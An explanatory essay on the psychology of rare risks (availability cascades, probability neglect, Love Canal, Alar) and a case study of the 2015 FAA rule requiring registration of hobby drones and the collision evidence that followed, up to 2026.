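# How public fear of rare harms shapes the rules for new technologies, from consumer drones to artificial intelligence

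## How people judge rare dangers and how fear can become law

Risk regulation is the body of law that limits the harm products, machines and industries do to people. Public opinion shapes much of it but follows the number of deaths only loosely. Americans in the late 1980s ranked hazardous waste sites first among the country's environmental problems, and Congress set aside billions of dollars to clean up abandoned ones. Collisions between cars and deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996, but hardly anyone thought of deer as a danger. Similarly, with consumer drones, mass shootings, nuclear power and artificial intelligence, a few dramatic incidents can lead to strict rules, while a larger harm that happens a little at a time leads to weak rules or none.

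Since the 1970s, psychologists, economists and lawyers have measured how people judge rare dangers and tried to explain how private worry turns into law. They disagree about whether the public's worry is a mistake, but most start from the same calculation.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a town has a gas store and a bad road junction. Engineers put the chance that the gas store explodes in any year at 1 in 1,000, and an explosion would kill 500 people. The expected harm is 500 divided by 1,000, or half a death a year. The junction kills three people every year, so its expected harm is three deaths a year, six times as much. If the town can afford to halve only one of the two dangers, choosing the junction would save an average of one and a half lives a year, while choosing the gas store would save a quarter of a life.

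A calculation of expected deaths leaves out whether they happen all at once. Five hundred deaths in one night could destroy a town, while 500 deaths at a junction over 167 years would not. The calculation also needs a probability, which nobody may have for a new technology. Even when the probability is known, citizens and governments may be right to respond to it differently. A single person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Probability Neglect* (2002). Across 200 million people, the same risk comes to 400 victims, which a regulator ought to care about.

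### Shortcuts, dread and neglected odds

People seldom have these figures to hand, so they use shortcuts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the best-known one the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since common things are usually easy to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Seeing a house on fire raises a person's estimate of fire risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) draws together research in which people overestimated deaths from accidents and electrocution, which reporters cover heavily, and underestimated deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma.

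People also judge some risks to be worse than others that cause the same number of deaths. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, aimed to help regulators anticipate public reactions. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on how risky they were, how strictly the government should control them, and qualities such as whether they seemed voluntary, familiar, controllable or catastrophic. Across 30 hazards, the researchers could predict almost perfectly how risky ordinary people thought each one was from a few ratings, chiefly how much dread it aroused and how likely a mishap was to kill. People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of nearly every scale.

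In research on risk perception, people feel dread when a risk seems catastrophic, uncontrollable or imposed by others, and that dread raises the demand for strict rules. It helps explain why flying worries people more than driving, where the driver has control. Newness adds to the fear, and Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, attributes the widespread fear of new technologies to uncertainty, meaning that science does not yet have enough answers about them. People also tend to see things as dangerous if they conflict with the values of their own group, which researchers call cultural cognition.

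Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. Someone who thinks plane crashes are common because he has just watched one on the news is misjudging the odds through the availability heuristic, while someone who refuses to fly despite knowing that crashes are very rare is neglecting the odds. Sunstein admits that it is often hard to tell which of the two is at work. The difference matters to a government that wants to calm people, because accurate figures might correct the first person but will do little for the second. Reassurance can even backfire. In some studies, people grew more worried after discussing a tiny risk, although most of what they heard was that the risk was tiny.

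Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) reports the standard experiment on probability neglect. Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and named the most they would pay to avoid that risk. For some the outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payment to avoid losing the money was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, roughly what people would pay if they multiplied the loss by its probability. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, although the shock had become 99 times as likely.

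Researchers interpret these results differently. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that people notice the step from no chance to some chance, and from near certainty to certainty, but that emotion makes them less sensitive to differences in between. Sunstein goes further, arguing that strong emotion makes people disregard the odds.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested the two interpretations against each other with 82 students in Basel. Each student first put a price on avoiding each of twelve drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of medicines with different side effects and different chances of getting them. They also chose between pairs of lotteries that replaced each side effect with the price the student had named. Since the stakes were worth the same to the student, the choices ought to have matched,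 but they matched only 54.7 per cent of the time. In the lotteries, the large majority of students behaved as if they weighed outcomes by probability. With the medicines, a much larger share behaved as if they simply avoided the worse side effect, whatever its chance. Printing the price beside the side effect did not close the gap, though some critics had suspected that it arises because money is expressed in numbers and side effects in words.

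All of these choices were imaginary. In the *Money does not stink* experiment, participants risked real monetary losses and real unpleasant smells, and they were again less sensitive to the odds when the smells were at stake.

Sunstein tried the idea on a question that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then facing, how far to cut arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a risk of cancer. Half of the four groups faced a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and half a risk of 1 in 100,000. Some groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read a description of a gruesome and intensely painful disease that eats away the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, reported the same experiment at Harvard Law School in 2008. These were the average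 payments:

| Group | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain wording | $71 | $194 |
| Chicago, vivid wording | $133 | $241 |
| Harvard, plain wording | $59 | $241 |
| Harvard, vivid wording | $211 | $250 |

The famous result is in the bottom row. Harvard students who had read the vivid description paid almost the same to avoid a risk ten times as large, and the median payment fell from $200 to $100. At Chicago, however, the average payment rose with the risk under both wordings, by 173 per cent under the plain one and 81 per cent under the vivid one, and the difference between those rises was not statistically significant. The Harvard groups were also very small, with as few as 13 students. The safer finding is that no group came close to paying ten times as much for ten times the protection, which is roughly what the standard theory of rational choice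 requires.

Some mistakes in judging rare dangers have nothing to do with fear. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, whose work Sunstein cites, found that people would pay the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Few people have a feel for the difference between such numbers, which all just seem small. Experience helps, though. One study found that frequent flyers, who have more to lose from excessive precautions, would spend less money and accept less waiting time than others to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

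### The availability cascade

The people in these experiments answered alone, with the experimenter controlling what they knew, but laws come from people acting in groups. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein described how a belief can spread through a group in an availability cascade. The more people repeat the belief, the more plausible it seems and the riskier it becomes to disagree, so it spreads further. A cascade usually begins with a striking event.

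Suppose a newspaper reports that a local dump is leaking. Ann, who lives nearby, tells people that it is making the neighbourhood ill. Ben knows nothing about it and takes her word. Clara would have dismissed Ann alone, but she hesitates to dismiss both of them. David then hears the story from all three and thinks that they can hardly all be wrong. Yet all three opinions rest on Ann's guess. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade, and they stress that nobody in it is being foolish, because people with little knowledge and little time ought to learn from others. A cascade needs many such people, and they must differ in how easily they are convinced. Otherwise everyone would change their minds at once or not at all.

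Suppose instead that Clara stays unconvinced but keeps quiet, because a neighbour who asks for more evidence while children may be sick looks heartless. David hears no doubt from her and assumes she believes the danger is real. Officials also hide their doubts to protect their reputations, and they have more at stake. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still sound worried in case the public later decides it was a disaster. Unlike people who are alarmed, sceptics have to explain themselves at length. As sceptics fall silent, newcomers hear only alarm, and some doubters begin to wonder what they have missed.

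Availability entrepreneurs are people or groups who understand how these cascades work and publicise incidents to start one. Environmental groups do this when they call a spill "a new Love Canal", as do companies that publicise the most outlandish damages awards because they want to limit lawsuits. Many are entirely sincere, because the people around them share the worry and so it looks well founded.

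Legislators get involved towards the end of the process. A pressure group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings and invite the group to testify. Journalists report the hearings, and citizens write letters and call talk shows. Because members of Congress care about their reputations, this attention puts pressure on them to act. Once a law exists, the group has new opportunities to raise the alarm.

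Public fear can arise without a cascade. When a crash alarms millions of people at once and each reaches the same conclusion independently, the availability heuristic is enough to explain their fear.

### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal there. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, and in early 1978 the EPA judged that these levels posed no threat.

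By then newspapers in the area were running many stories about burnt children and black sludge. In June 1978 the stories reached Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, who went door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. Health officials answered with studies that showed no sign of leukaemia, but did not explain the results. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and called for the temporary removal of pregnant women and children under two. The remaining residents reasonably asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed within weeks to move 239 families at the state's expense.

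Scientists who re-examined the evidence from Love Canal soon signalled that the danger was smaller than people thought. Fear grew anyway, fed by new studies that were later discredited. One, leaked to the press in 1980 before peer review, reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That May, a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the removal of another 700 families. That year Congress also passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up old dumps. By 1994 Congress had allocated a total of $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents.

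This account may be too neat. The EPA was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before the 1978 headlines, so Love Canal explains Superfund's timing and force better than it explains why anyone wanted such a law. Kuran and Sunstein also rely mainly on Gibbs's own books and on one by Aaron Wildavsky, a scholar skeptical of environmental scares. They claim only that nobody has proved a significant risk at Love Canal, which doesn't show that there was none.

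In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, extrapolated from unfinished rodent tests that Alar, a pesticide used on apples, would give cancer to about 1 in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to it, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign. The EPA put the risk at 1 in 111,000, but by then people had stopped buying apples. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The scare led the manufacturer to stop selling Alar in the United States that year, before any ban took effect.

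The EPA later lowered its estimate again, to 1 in 250,000. For the same number of children, that means about 80 to 100 cancers instead of several thousand. Parents might want to eliminate that risk too, but would probably prefer to do so without the collapse of the apple trade. Not everyone accepts the lower figures. A United Nations panel thought even the EPA's revised number was too high, while David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the case against Alar had rested on solid science.

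Kuran and Sunstein say openly that they chose these cases because they fit the theory. They write that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response in one case disagrees with the example, not the theory. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. They also accept that other forces can stop a cascade. Heavy coverage of AIDS in the 1980s, for instance, left many people's sexual behaviour unchanged, and they cannot say exactly why publicity influences people in some cases and not in others. The model is therefore better for describing a scare afterwards than for predicting one. Under the model, cascades can also spread true beliefs. For example, someone who complains alone about second-hand smoke looks petty, and it may take a campaign to make the complaint respectable.

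### Fear that comes too late

People also make the opposite mistake, and ignore small risks until a disaster. Householders on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps, then declines steadily as the memory fades. In insurance experiments, people also treat a risk below some threshold as zero and will pay next to nothing to cover it, but they will pay much more than the expected loss once the risk is above that threshold.

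People can underestimate a rare danger when they consider only a single exposure to it. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. That answer is defensible for one trip, but over 50,000 trips, close to a lifetime's driving, the chance adds up to about 1 in 80.

Complacency can spread from neighbour to neighbour as alarm does, and governments can be just as slow to act. By estimates from the early 1990s, tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. Kuran and Sunstein note that during the years when Love Canal filled the news, the federal government did little about smoking beyond printing warnings, and it was subsidising tobacco farmers.

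This makes it harder to judge any rule that follows a disaster. A sudden burst of public concern may raise attention from nearly nothing to the right level or push it far past that level, and the rise is equally sudden in both cases.

### From incident to rule

If these accounts are right, a rare event leads to a rule by a fairly regular route. An incident draws attention from the press and the public, attention turns into fear, people demand that politicians do something, and the politicians respond with a rule. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, dramatic incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offered a broader framework for explaining why events that experts rate as minor cause great public concern and large effects on society and the economy. The framework was meant to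 connect the technical assessment of a hazard to its psychology and its social and cultural setting.

The chain from incident to fear to law can break at any link, and often does. A reported sighting or a leaked study may turn out to be wrong. People may follow a story closely without being afraid, or be afraid and ask for nothing. The demand for a rule may come from elsewhere, such as an industry that wants protection from a competitor or an agency that has wanted new powers for years. Dates are usually the best evidence of whether fear caused a rule. If a draft law predates the incident, as the EPA's did at Love Canal, fear was at most part of the cause. Opinion polls from before and after the incident also help, as do records of who asked for the rule and the reasons they gave at the time.

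A rule prompted by fear can still be sensible, and an excessive rule can have other causes. A rule is proportionate if its cost and severity match the harm it prevents and are consistent with how similar risks are treated.

A natural first step in judging a rule is to estimate the expected number of people the technology would hurt without it, not only the number it could hurt in the worst case. These estimates can vary widely by source. The campaigners' figure for Alar and the EPA's last one differed by a factor of about sixty. If a technology has no record at all, it may be impossible to estimate the probability of harm. Sunstein criticizes people for fixing on the worst case, but he concedes that they might be right to do so when the probabilities can't be estimated. That concession matters most for technologies whose worst accident has not yet happened.

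Rules can also have costs and effects that their makers did not intend. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed and killed all 230 people on board. None of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile, but the government tightened airport security against terrorism, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. The measures made flying slower and more expensive, so some travellers drove instead, which is far more dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein think the measures may have caused more deaths than they prevented. But a rule that saves no lives may still do some good by making people less afraid, since fear is itself unpleasant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser compare airport screening to mounted police at night, who may catch fewer criminals than squad cars but calm people more with the sound of hooves.

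The remaining test is how the law treats similar risks. In experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, people who read about radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements, responded more strongly to a larger risk than to a smaller one. People who read about radiation from nuclear waste reacted no differently when the risk was ten times as large, one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, and they saw a greater threat than the radon group even when the risk was identical. The researchers estimated that outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in danger. A government that followed these reactions would spend far more on nuclear waste than on radon, even if both caused the same number of cancers.

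It might still have reasons to treat the two differently. Householders can test their own basements for radon, and the gas occurs naturally. Even Kuran and Sunstein do not think a government must always give priority to the rules that would save the most lives. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more people than regulating coal-fired power stations, bicycles should not necessarily come first. They ask only that people still hold such preferences after looking closely at the facts. So the test depends on which risks count as similar, and disagreements about a rule will often be about that.

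## The 2015 rule that made Americans register hobby drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees safety in American airspace, left hobby aircraft largely alone for decades. In 1981 it published voluntary guidelines that asked hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and keep away from airports. Many enthusiasts flew from club fields under the rules of the Academy of Model Aeronautics. Then small cameras, gyroscopes and autopilots became cheap. After Parrot released the AR.Drone in 2010 and DJI the Phantom in 2013, anyone with a few hundred dollars could send a camera thousands of feet up without any contact with a club or knowledge of the guidelines.

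In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of hobby drones to register. Pilots' reports of drones had risen steeply that year, but nobody had confirmed a collision between a civilian drone and a civilian aircraft in the United States, so the agency had to judge the danger with almost no accident record. The years of flying since then make it possible to check the judgement of both the agency and its critics.

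### From pilots' reports to a rule

The FAA received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014, and 1,133 in 2015 up to 9 December. On 12 August 2015 it issued a press release headed "Pilot Reports of Close Calls With Drones Soar in 2015". *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (Gettinger and Michel, 2015) recounts that the agency published the records nine days later, after an employee had leaked several hundred of them to the *Washington Post*. By then the FAA was calling them "possible encounters". Newspapers had already reported hundreds of close calls, and politicians cited those stories when they asked for new restrictions. According to the Academy of Model Aeronautics (2015), the FAA later conceded that it had no definition of a close call and that the phrase was "simply part of a news headline".

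The agency thus acted partly as an availability entrepreneur, but there was already demand for a rule. Senator Dianne Feinstein had introduced a bill on consumer drone safety in June, two months before the headline.

On 19 October, the Department of Transportation and the FAA announced that American law already required owners to register every aircraft, and that hobby drones were aircraft. They asked a task force from the drone and aviation industries to work out the details, and it reported on 21 November. The FAA published the rule on 16 December, and it took effect on 21 December.

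The rule covered any drone flown outdoors that weighed more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. A hobbyist had to give a name, a home address and an email address, pay $5, and mark every drone with the registration number. One registration covered all of a hobbyist's drones for three years. Children under 13 needed someone older to register for them. People who already flew drones had until 19 February 2016 to register.

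American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they issue it. They can skip this step for "good cause", and the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) gives the agency's reasons for doing so. The agency expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, half of them in the last three months. Many of the buyers would know nothing about aviation. Registration would let the FAA show them the safety rules before their first flight, and would help investigators find a drone's owner after an accident. The existing registry for aeroplanes also ran on paper, and the agency projected that using it for drones would cost the government and owners more than $775 million over five years.

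The public had some chance to comment. The FAA had taken comments on drone registration in February, as part of a broader proposal, and again in October, and it accepted comments on the finished rule until 15 January.

The figures that prompted the rushed rule are less alarming than they look. The FAA estimated that hobbyists flew 200,000 small drones in 2014. If all of those were still flying, and half of the 1.6 million sales came before October, hobbyists had about a million drones by the end of September 2015. On that estimate, the number of drones had grown about fivefold, as had the number of reports, which suggests that reports rose because there were more drones, not because owners had become more reckless. A regulator still had reason to worry, because the total danger grows with the number of drones even if each owner flies as carefully as before.

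None of the specific incidents the FAA listed was a collision with an aircraft. One drone crashed on the White House grounds, and another crashed into empty seats at the US Open tennis tournament. A third brought down a power line in West Hollywood. In Pasadena, debris from a falling drone cut and bruised an 11-month-old girl in a pushchair.

The fires on the list were more serious. In June 2015 a drone over a wildfire near Big Bear City, California, forced four firefighting aircraft to land and stopped all flights over the fire for two and a half hours. In July another drone kept aircraft away for 20 minutes from a fast-moving fire beside the road from Los Angeles to Las Vegas. The fire destroyed 18 vehicles and two trucks. The officers who directed the aircraft estimated that, without the interruption, they could have stopped it at under 100 acres.

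### Where the weight limit and the penalties came from

The 0.55-pound (250-gram) limit was based on the danger to people on the ground, not to aeroplanes. The task force considered how hard a drone would hit someone after falling from 500 feet, and looked at research on how much energy it takes to kill a person. It then estimated how often drones fail in the air and how many people in a crowded city would be outdoors and unprotected. For a 250-gram drone, it calculated less than one death on the ground for every 20 million flight hours.

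The task force left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them. Some members pointed out that small and medium birds, which average about four pounds, very rarely cause fatal crashes, and they wanted a limit that would allow drones posing a similar risk. The FAA adopted 250 grams and said that the danger to aircraft needed more research. So although the FAA hurried because of sightings near aircraft, the weight limit it chose was meant to protect pedestrians. Registration thresholds were much higher in other countries at the time, with France having recently chosen 2 kilograms and Canada using 35.

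An owner who failed to register a drone risked a civil penalty of up to $27,500, or a criminal fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison. The task force noted that the government had set these penalties to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders from hiding the ownership of aeroplanes, and it asked for a separate, proportionate policy for people who forgot to register. The FAA kept the maximum penalties but said it would rely on education and outreach and could also use milder administrative measures.

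The burden on someone who complied was very light. The FAA put the total cost to the government and drone owners at $56 million through 2020. The benefit was hard to estimate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that a registration number identifies an owner only if somebody recovers the drone after a crash. A pilot who sees a drone pass at 200 miles an hour can't read its number. Other critics thought the government should register guns first.

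### The court case and the return of the rule

John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, challenged the rule in court and represented himself. He relied on a 2012 law in which Congress wrote that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The law defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for recreation within the operator's sight, a definition that covers most hobby drones.

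On 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for John Taylor. The FAA had argued that it was not making a new rule, because aircraft already had to be registered and it had merely stopped exempting hobbyists. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Kavanaugh (2017) replied that the agency had created a new system, with fees, registration numbers and possible prison terms, for people who previously had no obligation to deal with the FAA. He accepted that registration might make flying somewhat safer, but held that the court had to follow the statute as written, which Congress was free to change. The ruling left registration in place for commercial drones.

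The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* welcomed the decision as a victory for the rule of law. The conservative think tank noted that the FAA could still punish hobbyists who endangered aircraft, because the 2012 law expressly preserved that power.

Taylor's victory lasted less than seven months. In December 2017 Congress restored the rule through a clause in the annual defence bill. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who had joined the challenge, reproduces the text. When the same appeals court next dealt with Taylor, it noted that Congress had acted soon after his win (D.C. Circuit, 2018). The FAA had issued the rule in a hurry and on a weak legal basis, but elected legislators brought it back after seeing two years of it, which makes it harder to dismiss registration as a passing panic.

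### What the pilots had seen

Gettinger and Michel, who worked at Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone in New York State, checked each of the pilots' reports. They removed duplicates and drones that had not interfered with aircraft, such as those over stadiums, and added some reports from other sources. One incident near an airport in Rhode Island had been filed under Plovdiv in Bulgaria because someone had swapped two letters of the airport code. Their final list had 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015.

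They classed an incident as a close encounter if the drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft, if the pilot declared a near mid-air collision or took evasive action, or if the pilot's description suggested danger, such as a comment that the drone "almost hit" the plane. Of all the incidents, 327, or 35.5 per cent, were close encounters. The other 594 were sightings, in which the drone was somewhere it should not have been but posed no clear threat of collision. Pilots put the distance at 50 feet or less in 51 cases. Ninety of the close encounters involved multi-engine commercial jets.

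The Academy of Model Aeronautics looked at 764 of the FAA's records and reached a figure ten times smaller. It counted only reports that used a phrase such as "near miss" or "near mid-air collision", and found 27 (3.5 per cent). Only ten reports (1.3 per cent) stated that a pilot had swerved or otherwise tried to avoid a drone.

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. If a pilot reported a drone 100 feet away and said nothing more, the Bard researchers counted a close encounter and the Academy did not. Each method gave almost the same result on later batches of reports as it had before. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* puts the share of close encounters at 36.2 per cent. Popular Science's *96 percent of pilot-reported drone sightings are totally benign* gives the Academy's count for early 2017 as 44 near misses among 1,270 reports,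 or 3.4 per cent.

Each definition has a weakness. The 500-foot threshold comes from encounters between two crewed aircraft, and pilots moving fast can only guess at distances. A pilot may also leave out the words "near miss" simply because nobody asked for them. The number of pilots who took evasive action is perhaps the most solid evidence of danger, and the two sides' figures are closer on this measure. Gettinger and Michel found 28 such cases, or 3 per cent of their total, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics (2016) found 14 in its next batch, or 2.4 per cent. Even this count misses some of the worst cases. A pilot over Charlottesville, Virginia, estimated that a drone had passed within 25 feet and said he'd had no time to react.

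The Academy found that some of the reported objects were not hobby drones. The records included military drones, some of which had crashed, as well as balloons, birds and something over Minnesota that "resembled a dog". Pilots had also reported objects at 20,000 feet and higher, which consumer drones can hardly reach. The Academy had a stake in the rule because its 180,000 members would have to register, but others reached similar conclusions. In late 2016 the FAA asked a joint safety team to review the sightings. The team included the FAA, the main airline pilots' union, private pilots, hobbyists and the manufacturer DJI. General Aviation News (2018) reported that the team found the vast majority of sightings posed little or no risk, and that it warned regulators against drawing firm conclusions from such inconsistent data. People looking up from the ground at night are likely to misidentify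 objects more often than trained pilots do.

The publicity may also have encouraged pilots to report sightings they would once have ignored. An FAA spokesperson attributed the rise in reports to greater awareness as well as to the growing number of drones. The monthly totals only weakly support the idea that the August headline mattered, since reports jumped from 128 in July 2015 to 193 in August but fell back to 127 in September.

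### An estimate from bird strikes

With so few collisions to study, Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond, of the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, turned to birds. The FAA has collected reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife since 1990, and a bird is roughly the size of a small drone. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?*, combined these records with a rough count of America's birds:

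1. Aircraft reported 13,414 collisions with birds and flying mammals in 2014, and about 10 billion birds live in American airspace. That is roughly one collision a year for every million birds.
2. They assumed that a bird spends half its life in the air, or 4,380 hours a year. This gives 3.06 × 10⁻⁵ collisions for every 100,000 hours that a bird flies.
3. About 20 per cent of collisions with an animal weighing 2 kilograms damage the aircraft. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 6.12 × 10⁻⁶ damaging collisions per 100,000 hours.
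4. About 0.2 per cent of such collisions injure or kill someone on board, which gives 6.12 × 10⁻⁸ per 100,000 hours.

If drones hit aircraft as often as birds do per hour of flight, a 2-kilogram drone would damage an aircraft once in 1.87 million years of flight and hurt someone on board once in 187 million years. Dourado and Hammond concluded that drones of up to 2 kilograms posed negligible risk. They thought the true rate was probably lower, because people, unlike birds, can reason about flight paths.

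A year of flight here means a full year of time in the air. If a million drones each flew ten hours a year, together they would fly ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of flight, every calendar year. At the estimated rate, they would damage one aircraft about every 1,600 calendar years.

The comparison used 25 years of real accidents instead of a few frightening anecdotes, and it showed how rarely even birds cause disasters. Only 12 wildlife strikes in the records had killed anyone, and the only one involving a commercial airline was a collision with two deer on a runway. But the researchers admitted that drones contain harder materials than birds, and that nobody had tested what happens when a jet engine sucks in a drone.

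Gettinger and Michel had described computer simulations by engineers at Virginia Tech in which a drone three feet across broke as many as three blades of a large jet engine and could cause it to fail. Birds can do more harm to helicopters than to airliners. In 2009 a red-tailed hawk brought down a helicopter in Louisiana, and eight people died.

### The collisions that followed

When Dourado and Hammond published their estimate in March 2016, they wrote that no consumer drone had ever collided with an aircraft in American airspace. That was probably true of confirmed collisions. But in April 2015 the pilot of a small Cessna heard a loud thump and later found gouges in the nose and no blood, which suggests the object was not a bird. In early 2017 the FAA still said it had confirmed no collision between a civilian aircraft and a civilian drone (General Aviation News, 2017).

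That September a hobby drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and damaged one of its rotor blades. On 9 January 2025 a drone hit a "Super Scooper" plane, owned by the government of Quebec, that had been dropping water on the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision left a 3-by-6-inch hole in the left wing, according to the U.S. Forest Service, but the crew landed safely. The Justice Department said that the plane had to stop work for a time. The drone's owner, Peter Akemann, had flown it into airspace closed because of the fire. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and DroneXL (2025) reported his sentencing in September 2025.

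The fullest official count comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Its figures appear in *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The board had opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States since 2006, and by September 2025 it had determined that five of these were collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

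In early 2017, the FAA knew of no damaging drone collisions. At ten million flight hours a year, Dourado and Hammond's rate implies about a 1 in 200 chance of even one in the next eight and a half years. Two certainly happened, and there may have been five, assuming that none happened before early 2017.

Even if drones flew a hundred million hours a year instead of ten million, the estimated rate would mean one damaging collision in about 160 years. The FAA's forecasts for 2025 put the fleet at about 2.9 million drones, a million of them commercial. For the estimated rate to produce five damaging collisions in that time, every one of these drones would have had to fly more than nine hours a day. If the five include harmless bumps, each drone would still have had to fly nearly two hours a day, every day of the year, and many drones go unused for months.

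The estimate was therefore too low, probably by a factor of hundreds. One reason is that it averages over all birds, most of which rarely come near an aircraft, while drones and aircraft tend to fly in the same places. Gettinger and Michel found the most incidents around New York, Los Angeles and Miami, and 59 per cent of incidents with a recorded distance were within five miles of an airport. Wildfires also attract both people filming with drones and low-flying planes.

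The assumption that birds fly twelve hours a day came from a study of birds near wind turbines in California, and was then applied to every species in the country. If the average bird flies for only two and a half hours a day, the collision rate per hour of flight is about five times higher. The true number of collisions is also higher than 13,414, because pilots and airlines report bird strikes voluntarily.

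Dourado and Hammond probably also had too much faith in drone owners. A bird can see an approaching plane and usually gets out of the way, but a person on the ground watching a small screen may not know a plane is nearby.

Correcting the error does not make drones a great danger. Even if the board has missed several collisions for each one it confirmed, the total would be tiny compared with the 13,414 bird strikes reported in 2014 alone, and nobody was hurt in the two collisions described here. But "one in 1.87 million years" was no safer a guide to policy than "close calls soar", because a calculation can be wrong by a factor of hundreds and still sound as precise as a correct one.

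The estimate also leaves out the harm drones can cause without a collision. The 2015 fires grew while aircraft waited on the ground for a drone to leave. By August of that year, the Forest Service had counted 13 wildfires in which suspected drones had interfered with aircraft, up from four in all of 2014. Registration does little to prevent this either, since registered owners can still ignore airspace closures.

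### Near misses and a reported hit in 2025 and 2026

Newer reports show that pilots still encounter drones near airports. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed near misses involving passenger jets at the country's 30 busiest airports, using reports that pilots and others send voluntarily to a NASA safety database. Drones accounted for 122 of the 240 near misses over the previous decade, and for almost two thirds of those in 2024. The number of drone near misses is still small, at about 12 a year across the 30 airports, and their share may have risen partly because other kinds of near miss became rarer.

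The total number of sightings has changed little. ASIS International's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says that the FAA now receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports a month. In 2015 the agency received about 100 drone reports of all kinds a month. The two counts may not cover quite the same incidents, but there are more drones now, so the number of reports per drone has probably fallen. Registration may have helped, and so may the height limits and airport warnings that manufacturers have built into drones, but their effects can't be separated using these reports.

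Commercial drone use is growing faster than hobby use. The GAO cites FAA forecasts that the hobby fleet will grow only from 1.87 million in 2025 to 1.93 million in 2029, while the commercial fleet grows from under a million to 1.18 million. Companies want to fly drones beyond their operators' sight, for deliveries and other purposes. Drones and other aircraft will need to detect and communicate with each other, which registering hobbyists alone won't achieve. The GAO's auditors found that the FAA had no specific plan for this with clear roles and technical milestones.

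On 29 June 2026 the pilot of a JetBlue Airbus A321 from Las Vegas told controllers that a drone had hit the plane just above the cockpit at about 3,000 feet, on its way into John F. Kennedy airport in New York. The plane landed safely, and the airline took it out of service for inspection. South China Morning Post's *Passenger jet reports striking drone approaching JFK airport to land* (2026) quotes JetBlue as having "found no damage or evidence of a collision". ABC News' *JetBlue flight reports striking drone while landing at JFK* (2026) reported that the FAA's inspection also found no evidence of a strike.

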